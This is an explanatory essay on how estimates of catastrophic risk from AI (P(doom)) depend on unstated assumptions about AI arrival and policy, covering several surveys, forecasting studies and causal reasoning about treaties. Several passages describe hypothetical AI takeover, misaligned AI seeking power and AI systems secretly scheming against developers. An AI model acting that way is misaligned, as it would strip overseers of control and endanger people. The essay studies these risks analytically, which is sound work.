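In 2023, people interested in AI risk compared lists of P(doom) estimates ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. These lists mix answers to different questions. Some estimates assume that advanced AI arrives, and some also assume how developers build it. Others include a guess about how well the world will respond. Many come from questions that specify none of these conditions, so respondents make their own assumptions.

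### Estimates that assume the technology arrives

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, gave his own probabilities for entrants to challenge. The main one was a 15% chance that humanity would "go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential" because it lost control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), conditional on AGI "being developed by 2070". By AGI he meant AI that transforms the world as much as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less would. An essay that moved the 15% to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million.

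FTX went bankrupt that November. Open Philanthropy, another large funder, ran a smaller contest in 2023 on nearly the same question: the probability of "an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system", again conditional on AGI by 2070. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

This condition fixes one human choice and leaves the others open. If governments halted AI development until 2071, the condition would not be met, so the chance of such a halt doesn't lower the 15%. But the figure depends on how much safety research people do, which laws they pass and how hard companies compete, and neither contest specified what entrants should assume about these. Michael Dickens, a commentator on the first contest, noticed that the answer even depended on the Future Fund, because a high estimate would lead it to spend more on safety, which would lower the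 risk.

We can remove the condition using Beckstead's other figures. He gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and 60% by 2100, with about twice as much weight at the start of the period as at the end. If the weight declines linearly, the chance of AGI by 2070 is about 41%. The chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and then leads to catastrophe is 0.41 × 15%, or about 6%. Someone with these beliefs could report 15% if they assume AGI arrives by 2070, or 6% if they don't.

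The 6% is the better figure to set beside a well-known estimate by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith split the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically at a high level (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
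- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some misaligned systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probabilities of Carlsmith's premises multiply to about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to about 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an entry in the Future Fund contest, explains that Carlsmith and the fund could have agreed completely and still reported different numbers. Carlsmith's figure includes the chance that the technology doesn't arrive, and it counts only catastrophes before 2070. The fund's question assumes that AGI has been developed and sets no deadline for a catastrophe. Dropping the first premise alone raises Carlsmith's original estimate to about 8%.

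Such chains also contain forecasts about people that are easy to miss. For the same essay, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the probabilities of a similar set of steps, starting from the invention of AGI. On average, they gave a 97% chance that there would be strong incentives to build and use AGI, and an 85% chance that AGI would receive inputs that give it the power to cause a lot of damage. Multiplying the six average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. The essay's own estimate is 1.6%, because it argues that averages mislead when people are uncertain by orders of magnitude. If a law against giving AGI such inputs halved the 85% and left the later steps unchanged, the 18.7% would fall to about 9%.

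The survey was about AGI that gets out of control, so another factor in its estimate is the chance, 62.5% on average, that nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. Oddly, this estimate of AI risk would go down if people became more likely to misuse AGI on purpose.

### "If anyone builds it"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at practically every mental task. Their full claim is narrower than the title. They regard extinction as practically certain if someone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with something like today's understanding of AI. "Anyone" also implies that it makes no difference whether a careful company or a reckless one gets there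 first.

The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not an overall probability of extinction, because it doesn't account for how likely the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want is. A reader who put the claim at 99% and gave a ban a 40% chance of holding would have an overall risk of 0.6 × 99%, or about 59%.

Some people who dislike P(doom) have suggested always reporting two figures, one assuming superintelligence is built soon with present techniques, and one taking everything into account. This would separate how hard the problem is from how competently humanity will handle it. A critic replied that techniques will have changed by the time anyone can build superintelligence, so the first figure could greatly overstate the risk on the current course, and that people would still quote it as a forecast. RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, was often presented as a forecast,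 which suggests that the worry about misquotation is realistic, though such a misreading wouldn't make the figure itself wrong.

### Estimates that include the response

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10. His estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together". Estimates that assumed business as usual would have been substantially higher, but he thought they would mislead because people will probably respond as the dangers grow. He compares all existential risks combined to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expects people to remove one before pulling the trigger. That suggests the total risk would be about twice as high under business as usual, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from AI.

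Ord's figure also allows for the technology not arriving. He starts from a roughly 1 in 2 chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task will appear within the century. If practically all of the risk comes from such AI, his 10% overall corresponds to about 20% given arrival. Ord's overall estimate is lower than Beckstead's 15%, but his estimate may be slightly higher than Beckstead's when both are conditional on arrival.

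Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reassessed these risks and found no clear direction of change for AI. For climate change, he gives two separate reasons why his estimate fell. People cut emissions below what business as usual would have produced, which lowered the risk. Scientists also narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, which showed that the risk had been lower all along. He doesn't divide up the AI estimate this way, but his list of developments also mixes changes in the risk with changes in what is known about it. He thinks the race between the largest technology companies made things worse, new interest from governments made them better, and the move from game-playing agents to language models had mixed effects. An overall estimate can stay at about 1 in 10 even after large changes, if they cancel out.

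A ban on dangerous AI can be one of the responses inside an overall estimate. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists but has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
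- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

They treat these as layers of protection, so humanity is lost only if all four fail. If *t*, *b*, *a* and *o* are the chances that each layer works, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

$$P(\text{destruction}) = (1-t)(1-b)(1-a)(1-o)$$

Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. AI taking over government does not count by itself. The period is a few thousand years, so a ban has to last that long to count. The paper gives several illustrative sets of probabilities. The last two columns below show the risk recalculated with no ban and with both plateaus ruled out.

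| Outlook | Chance that each layer works (*t*, *b*, *a*, *o*) | Overall risk | Risk with no ban | Risk if someone builds such AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 66% | 73% | 81% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 48% | 68% | 72% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 22% | 27% | 30% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6% | 13% | 25% |

The cultural plateau fan could truthfully answer 48%, 68% or 72%, depending on the question. The alignment fan and the moderate optimist, in the lower two rows, disagree mainly about whether anyone will build extremely powerful AI. If someone does, their risk estimates are 30% and 25%. Overall, the alignment fan reports more than three times as much risk as the moderate optimist, which readers are likely to mistake for a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

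Cappelen and colleagues don't offer any row as their own estimate, but they argue that it is hard to get the overall risk below 5%. To get it down to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must also give at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work. They are doubtful about a ban, because every developer would share the risk with the whole world but keep most of the reward. They think an accident might persuade people to agree to one.

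The layers are hard to separate because one can affect another. In one of the paper's examples, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Better oversight could therefore make a ban less likely, so raising *o* in the formula while assuming that *b* stays the same would be wrong.

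### Surveys and tournaments that leave it open

The largest surveys leave respondents to make their own assumptions about human choices. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One version of the question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Another version asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. Its median was 10%, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Different respondents answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers plainly depend a good deal on wording. Neither version mentions policy, so each answer also depends on the respondent's unstated forecast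 of political decisions.

Forecasting tournaments have the same gap. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions.

It is hard to tell from the headline figures how much of a challenge they are. A superforecaster might give a low number because AGI seems unlikely this century, because governments will probably control it, or because it would be fairly safe anyway. Doubts about whether AGI will arrive are compatible with a high answer to Open Philanthropy's own question, which assumes that it does. The tournament also counted only extinction, whereas Open Philanthropy's question counted permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. (Some newer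 studies ask for the risk under several policies.)

### Christiano's figures

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center after working at OpenAI, published an unusually full set of estimates in April 2023. He gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, meaning they end up governing the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people. He added 7% for a later takeover by AI that other AI had built, for a total of 22%. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period at 46%. Christiano warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, and said that an answer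 might be 33% one day and 66% another.

Two people who agreed with Christiano about everything could therefore report 11% and 46% if one meant death from an AI takeover and the other meant any irreversible failure. Christiano told a reader who asked that all of these figures allow for people doing their best to reduce the risk.

Another reader preferred to separate the technical problem from the politics, and put the risk at over 95% if governance was absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano replied that he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort at all to avoid it. He then clarified that this figure was for AI systems built by humans, so it should be compared with his 15% estimate. If nobody ever made any effort, he expected the risk to reach perhaps 80–90%.

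Christiano was uneasy about the condition attached to his estimate, and wrote that "it doesn't seem like a fully coherent counterfactual". Voluntary measures are difficult to separate from regulation, and both are difficult to separate from ordinary business. A company that wants to sell an AI system has to make it do roughly what customers ask, which already involves some alignment work. Christiano thought this commercial motive, along with modest concern among staff, might be enough to prevent a takeover. His wording also varied between no policy effort, which leaves companies free to try to prevent one, and no effort to avoid takeover, which seems to rule that out and ought to be riskier. When someone asked what would happen to reckless developers, he had to specify that police forces and armies would buy AI and use it to enforce the law, but legislators would not pass many new laws against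 AI.

Imperial College's estimate of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, which was unrealistic but clear enough to simulate. "No effort" on AI safety is less clear, because some of that effort is also part of building the product. It would be easier to ask about a scenario in which companies do whatever safety work pays for itself and governments pass no further laws.

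The gap between 15% and 50% still shows that Christiano expected human effort to remove most of the risk. But we can't infer from it how much any particular law would help, because the 15% is an average over all the efforts he thought people might make, and much of the reduction could come from companies making their own products safer.

The other reader's 95% assumed instead that whatever measures people tried would be insufficient for the actual size of the risk. That makes the figure almost true by definition, since measures that fail to prevent a catastrophe are insufficient. The remaining 5% is the chance of surviving by luck. The 95% and the 50% therefore conflicted less directly than they seemed to, although Christiano thought there was a real disagreement behind them. He saw no good reason to be confident that takeover would be both a serious problem and hard to fix.

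### Asking for a policy instead of a probability

Yudkowsky regards P(doom) as an unhelpful way to compare views. He has suggested asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" One possible answer is that no policy is needed. This question makes human choices explicit. Two people who answer "routine testing by companies" and "a worldwide ban" reveal more about how they think AI works than if they had said 5% and 60%.

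Critics asked whose policy he meant. It could be a treaty, a rule made by American regulators or a change of practice at the leading AI companies, and the answer depends on what each of them can do. They also asked why there should be only one policy, when several measures might work together even though none would be enough alone. This objection is easy to meet, because a combination of measures can count as a policy. The word "necessary" is a bigger problem, because if either of two different policies would prevent extinction, neither is necessary and the question has no correct answer. Asking for *a* minimal policy that would be sufficient avoids this.

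A harder objection to answer is that the question treats safety as all or nothing. Every policy leaves some risk, so "prevent" needs a threshold for acceptable risk. In the earlier invented example, guarded development carries an 8.6% risk of catastrophe, so it is sufficient for someone who will accept a 10% risk but not for someone whose limit is 5%. They would answer Yudkowsky's question differently even though they agree on every probability.

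One defender compared the question to asking what it would take to fix a door. A sensible person says it needs a new hinge, without giving the probability that the hinge will work. A critic replied that doors are much easier to understand than the future, and that nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for 50 years. The all-or-nothing wording seems natural to people who think superintelligence would certainly be fatal, because then all that matters is whether anyone builds it. People who see the risk as a matter of degree dispute part of what the question assumes.

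Another participant in that debate thought the most useful numbers are probabilities of a bad outcome given both the facts about misalignment and the strategy for reducing the risk. For example, one could estimate the risk of takeover if AI systems secretly scheme against their developers and the leading company has a three-year lead to spend on safety. This matches Savage's layout of acts and states. Like Yudkowsky's question, it has the advantage of tying every figure to a stated strategy, but it doesn't require any strategy to be perfect.

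### One set of beliefs, four answers

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two researchers agree about everything. Both think there is a 60% chance that someone builds AGI by 2070, and for simplicity they ignore AGI after that date. If someone builds it, they think strong and weak safety rules are equally likely, with a 10% risk of catastrophe under strong rules and a 30% risk under weak ones. They think that risk would be 60% if nobody tried to prevent a catastrophe, but they are sure that people will try.

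| Question | Their shared answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is an AI catastrophe? | 12% |
| How likely is it if AGI arrives by 2070? | 20% |
| How likely is it if AGI arrives and safety rules are weak? | 30% |
| How likely is it if AGI arrives and nobody tries to make it safe? | 60% |

If one researcher answers the first question, in a survey, and the other answers the last, in an interview, their published figures will be 12% and 60%. A list of P(doom) figures would make the second researcher look five times as worried as the first.

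## What do experts say when asked for the risk under different policies?

Researchers can avoid some of the confusion around P(doom) by describing two policies to the same experts and asking for the risk under each. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did this with 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to status, and reading the reasons clears up disagreements that come only from misunderstood definitions. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

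The study covers 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 could rate the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 could rate environmental harm. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The average number of points on the top level is the panel's probability of catastrophe from that risk.

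"Catastrophe" has a much lower threshold here than in most P(doom) estimates. It means more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied, so a large enough financial loss would count on its own. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%, but that one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

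### Business as usual and pragmatic mitigations

The experts gave each answer twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The experts received no further description of either policy.

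Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The table shows some of the most serious risks. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI that can, for example, deceive people, attack computer systems or help develop weapons. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

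| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | about 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

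The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The experts who commented on these tended to give structural reasons. One wrote that power is hard to spread because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it.

The panel thinks that sensible, affordable efforts would remove roughly half of the worst risks within five years. Because the same people rated both scenarios, an expert's general pessimism affects both figures, but it only partly cancels out. If someone doubles every probability, the share of risk removed stays the same but the gap in percentage points doubles. This matters because the panel may well lean towards concern. Some members nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

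### What the experts may have pictured

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the policies short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP to spend on safety, would anchor the answers to a number whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. The six people in a pilot took "pragmatic" to mean realistic near-term measures, as intended. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, which makes the comparison between the scenarios less reliable.

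The experts' written comments suggest how much the policies they imagined could vary. One expert, rating toxic content, had in mind stronger default filters, labels on synthetic media, pressure from advertisers and targeted enforcement against harassment. Another, rating discrimination, had in mind audits for bias, more diverse training data, human oversight and basic compliance with regulations. This expert still gave severe harm a 20% chance, partly because organisations might apply the measures unevenly or evade them. Other experts could have assumed that the measures would work.

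An average hides differences in the measures that experts pictured. An average fall of 10 points could mean that everybody pictured moderate measures and expected a fall of about 10 points. It could also mean that half the panel pictured strong measures and expected a fall of 20 points, while the other half pictured weak ones and expected no fall. These two cases would have very different implications for a government deciding how strong its measures should be.

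"Business as usual" is also less definite than it sounds. Unlike the Medium climate scenario, with its cut-off in 2025, the Delphi scenario has no rule for measures that are on their way. The European Union had already passed its AI Act when the experts answered, for example, but some of its enforcement powers were due to take effect only in August 2026. An expert could count those powers as existing practice or as an additional mitigation. (Whether business as usual is the right baseline at all is a separate question.)

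Saeri and colleagues also warn against concluding that the risks that fell furthest are the easiest to reduce. Higher risks have more room to fall, since a 6% risk can't drop by 10 points. That can't be the whole explanation, because concentration of power started slightly higher than competitive dynamics but fell by 7 points instead of 10. However, this is weak evidence that competitive dynamics is easier to reduce, because the 95% intervals for the two starting figures overlap (12–25% and 12–22%) and partly different groups of people rated the two risks.

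The estimate for competitive dynamics may have fallen so far partly because the study defines this risk as developers and states racing ahead and releasing unsafe systems. Companies and governments that are making a real effort to address the risks from AI are already racing less recklessly, so the condition itself excludes part of the risk. The same is true of "governance failure", another of the 24 risks, which means regulation that is too weak or too slow. For AI that pursues its own goals, the outcome is more clearly separate from the policy.

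Finally, nobody should add the risks together. Twenty-four risks of at least 5% each sum to more than 120%, which can't be the probability of anything. The categories overlap, so a single attack with an AI-designed weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Catastrophes may also share causes. If 18 risks of exactly 10% were independent, the chance of at least one would be

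$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

but if they always struck together it would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability. Their study therefore gives no total risk of AI catastrophe under either policy.

### The risk of an epidemic with and without safeguards

Naming the measures is easier when the study covers a single danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025, concerns large language models (LLMs) and epidemics that people cause. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's answers were:

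- 0.3% as a baseline;
- 1.25% if AI greatly widened access to dangerous laboratory skills;
- 0.4% if AI did so but two safeguards were in place.

Under the first safeguard, AI companies would keep the weights of their leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's refusals. Under the second, major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. Based on these medians, the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

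This is much closer to the statement a legislator needs. It names the measures, and anyone could check in 2028 whether the screening laws exist. The last two answers assume the same technology, so the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% reflects only the safeguards. But the 0.4% assumes both safeguards are in place, and different people control them. A company can protect its own models but can't pass a law on DNA orders, and it can't tell from this figure how much protecting its models would reduce the risk.

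The 1.25% estimate is not conditional on any stated policy. An expert who expected governments to introduce some screening anyway may have allowed for it in that estimate. If so, the fall to 0.4% understates the safeguards' effect compared with having none.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a calculation to estimate that the annual probability of an epidemic from an attack by one person might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI provided certain kinds of help. That increase would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, though safeguards could lower the risk significantly. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similar medians, with high uncertainty.

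### A condition that AI met years early

The institute also asked about the risk if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert's answer was 1.5%, five times the baseline. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But when the institute ran the test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

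The experts had badly misjudged when AI would meet the condition, but this doesn't make the 1.5% wrong, because that figure assumed the condition was met. The mistake affects the 0.3% baseline more, since it averages over futures in which AI passes the test and futures in which it doesn't. For example, an expert who gave AI a 5% chance of passing by early 2026 must have put the risk at about 0.24% if it failed, because 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24% is about 0.3%. Once AI had passed, the expert's answers implied that the overall risk had risen from 0.3% to 1.5%.

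Later forecasts did not rise to that level. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after AI had passed the test. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the event now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The most likely explanation is that passing the test implied less about AI's other abilities than forecasters had assumed when the question was hypothetical. Someone who imagined AI beating virologists years ahead of schedule probably also imagined other advances, including in its ability to help a beginner at the laboratory bench. The two panels also differed, and the later one may have expected better safeguards.

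*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial that tested that ability directly. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use LLMs. Of the people with LLMs, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

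Parry and colleagues had asked their panel to predict these results. The median forecaster expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed and 12% of the other group. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest from the results, at 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 16% and 8%. Of the 65 forecasters who returned after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together.

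So AI had met one of the institute's conditions, the virology test, but was far from meeting another, giving a large share of non-experts dangerous skills. The experts had estimated nearly the same risk for both, 1.5% and 1.25%. If an assessment had said only that the risk was about 1.5% "if AI becomes highly capable in biology", nobody could have known in late 2025 whether that figure applied.

The trial doesn't settle how much AI helps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with LLMs answered over 17% of computer-based biology questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices without them. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials over- or underestimate the real-world effect. The trial's models are also more than a year old, and much stronger ones have come out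 since.

Parry and colleagues therefore asked the forecasters what the risk would be if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the other group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The earlier panel gave a similar figure, 1.25%, if AI spread dangerous skills to half of non-experts, although the skills were not identical. The agreement could be a coincidence, but it suggests that experts may be more consistent in estimating the risk under a given condition than in predicting when AI will meet that condition.

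### Scenarios about technology, and scenarios about policy

Many studies that ask for conditional risks vary how capable AI becomes but do not specify the policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives estimates from May and June 2026 for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median estimate was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and 5% and 10% with rapid progress.

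These numbers show that experts think the pace of progress matters a great deal, but they don't show what anyone could do about it. Participants said faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before the death toll got that high. The rise from 2% to 10% therefore includes each expert's implicit guess about how well governments would respond.

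*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also separates its estimates by level of capability. For each level, experts estimate the values that go into each step of a model of how harm could occur. In principle, an analyst could then change the values for the steps that a policy affects and recalculate the risk, as in the earlier example of a law that halved the probability of one step in a chain.

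A survey can also ask about the risk under a single policy condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk that Soares gave in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

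The wording was otherwise the same as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median was 5%. Kestin and Soares think the added condition may have pushed the answers up, but other differences could also explain the gap. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk on AI extinction, answered more than two years after the researchers, and picked from bands instead of writing a number. Giving the condition to a random half of the audience would have shown what difference it made.

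Another approach starts with possible futures and works back to the policies. In 2023, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, worked with the Future of Life Institute on four possible states of the world in 2030 and asked experts which developments would push the world towards each. This can identify policies worth asking about, though researchers would still have to ask for the risk under each one.

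### How much the wording settles

The table compares the conditions by whether an observer could later tell that the world had met them.

| Study | What the condition specifies | Could an observer tell whether it held? |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | a general level of effort by governments and organisations | only roughly, since no measures are named |
| Kestin and Soares | companies "largely unimpeded" | in clear cases, but not with moderate regulation |
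| Forecasting Research Institute, on epidemics | a level of AI assistance and two named safeguards | mostly, though "protected against jailbreaks" is a matter of degree |
| Parry and colleagues | success rates in a repeated trial | yes, if someone runs the trial |
| Forecasting Research Institute, on major risks | what AI can do by 2030 | roughly, since it requires an overall judgment of AI's abilities |

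Conditions about policy are less precise than those about test results and trials, partly because a policy has more parts to specify, such as who must comply, by when and how strictly. But a policy condition can be as precise as one about a test result. In the institute's 2026 survey, for example, experts forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

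Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because the models had already been released. If the survey had used a looser phrase, such as "governments restrict dangerous AI", people could have disagreed about whether the suspension counted. The panel forecast how likely the restriction defined in the survey was, but researchers could also use that restriction as a condition and ask for the risk of catastrophe with and without it.

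Asking for the risk under each policy is more precise, but every policy adds another round of questions. Saeri and colleagues' experts already had to rate two scenarios for each risk, along with the vulnerability of 14 industries and the responsibilities of seven kinds of actor. Few people know enough about both AI and the danger in question, and formal elicitation is slow and expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes strong interest in testing whether language models could replace some of the experts, but also doubts about the method because it has so little evidence behind it.

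Experts' risk estimates for two vaguely described scenarios can still show that they expect policy to matter, and which dangers they expect to remain. But when the scenario doesn't name specific measures, an expert who gives the same risk under both may think policy is useless or may have imagined weak policies.

The gap between scenarios doesn't by itself establish that adopting the policy would reduce the risk by that amount. It also doesn't show which measure in a package accounts for the gap, or whether that measure is worth its cost. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the cost, feasibility or effectiveness of particular measures, and suggest a separate Delphi study to assess them.

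## Does a conditional forecast show what a policy would do?

The risk of AI catastrophe "with a treaty" can mean two things. It can mean the probability of catastrophe in worlds where governments turn out to have signed a treaty, written P(outcome | policy). It can also mean the probability of catastrophe if something outside the situation brought the treaty into force, whatever else was going on, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as P(outcome | do(policy)). A government deciding whether to sign needs the second probability.

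A conditional forecast does not show what a policy would do when the policy's adoption is evidence about something else that affects the outcome. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a pseudonymous blog post by Dynomight, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer and thinner and smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death only a little, if at all.

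A climate model run estimates the warming that would follow if emissions were set to a given course, which is the figure with "do" in it. The emissions are an input, and the run does not use them as evidence about how strongly the climate responds. In Hausfather's runs of the 2026 scenarios, versions of the emulator that produce less warming and versions that produce more all received the same emissions for a given scenario. A historian in 2100 would also use the emissions as evidence. If the world had cut emissions sharply after 2040, one reason might be that warming had turned out worse than expected, so the historian would give more weight to the versions that produce more warming and infer more warming from the same emissions.

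Forecasters who think about AI usually have no such model. When they are asked to picture a world with a treaty, they may wonder how the treaty came about, and a likely answer is that something frightened governments into signing.

### A treaty that looks harmful

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that AI becomes visibly dangerous. If it does, governments sign a treaty 80% of the time, and otherwise they sign 10% of the time. When the danger is visible, the risk of catastrophe is 30% with a treaty and 60% without. When it isn't, the risk is 2% with a treaty and 5% without. In 10,000 such worlds, the average results would be:

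| Situation | Worlds | Risk | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible danger, treaty | 2,400 | 30% | 720 |
| Visible danger, no treaty | 600 | 60% | 360 |
| No visible danger, treaty | 700 | 2% | 14 |
| No visible danger, no treaty | 6,300 | 5% | 315 |

A forecaster who conditions on observing a treaty counts the catastrophes in the worlds that have one, and does the same for the worlds without:

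$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{treaty}) = \frac{720 + 14}{2{,}400 + 700} \approx 24\%$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{no treaty}) = \frac{360 + 315}{600 + 6{,}300} \approx 10\%$$

The treaty seems to more than double the risk, although it lowers the risk in both kinds of world. This happens because 77% of the worlds with a treaty have visible danger, compared with 9% of the worlds without one. To find what the treaty does, we have to impose it in every world, and then withhold it in every world, while leaving the chance of visible danger at 30%:

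$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid do(\text{treaty})) = 0.3 \times 30\% + 0.7 \times 2\% = 10.4\%$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid do(\text{no treaty})) = 0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 5\% = 21.5\%$$

So the treaty roughly halves the risk. The 24% is still the right estimate for someone who knows only that governments have signed and wants to know how worried to be, but not for someone deciding whether to sign.

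The reversal doesn't depend on finely tuned numbers. With everything else unchanged, the treaty would look harmful as long as governments were less than about 51% likely to sign without visible danger. The bias can also make a treaty look more effective than it is, if the governments that sign are mostly ones that were already careful.

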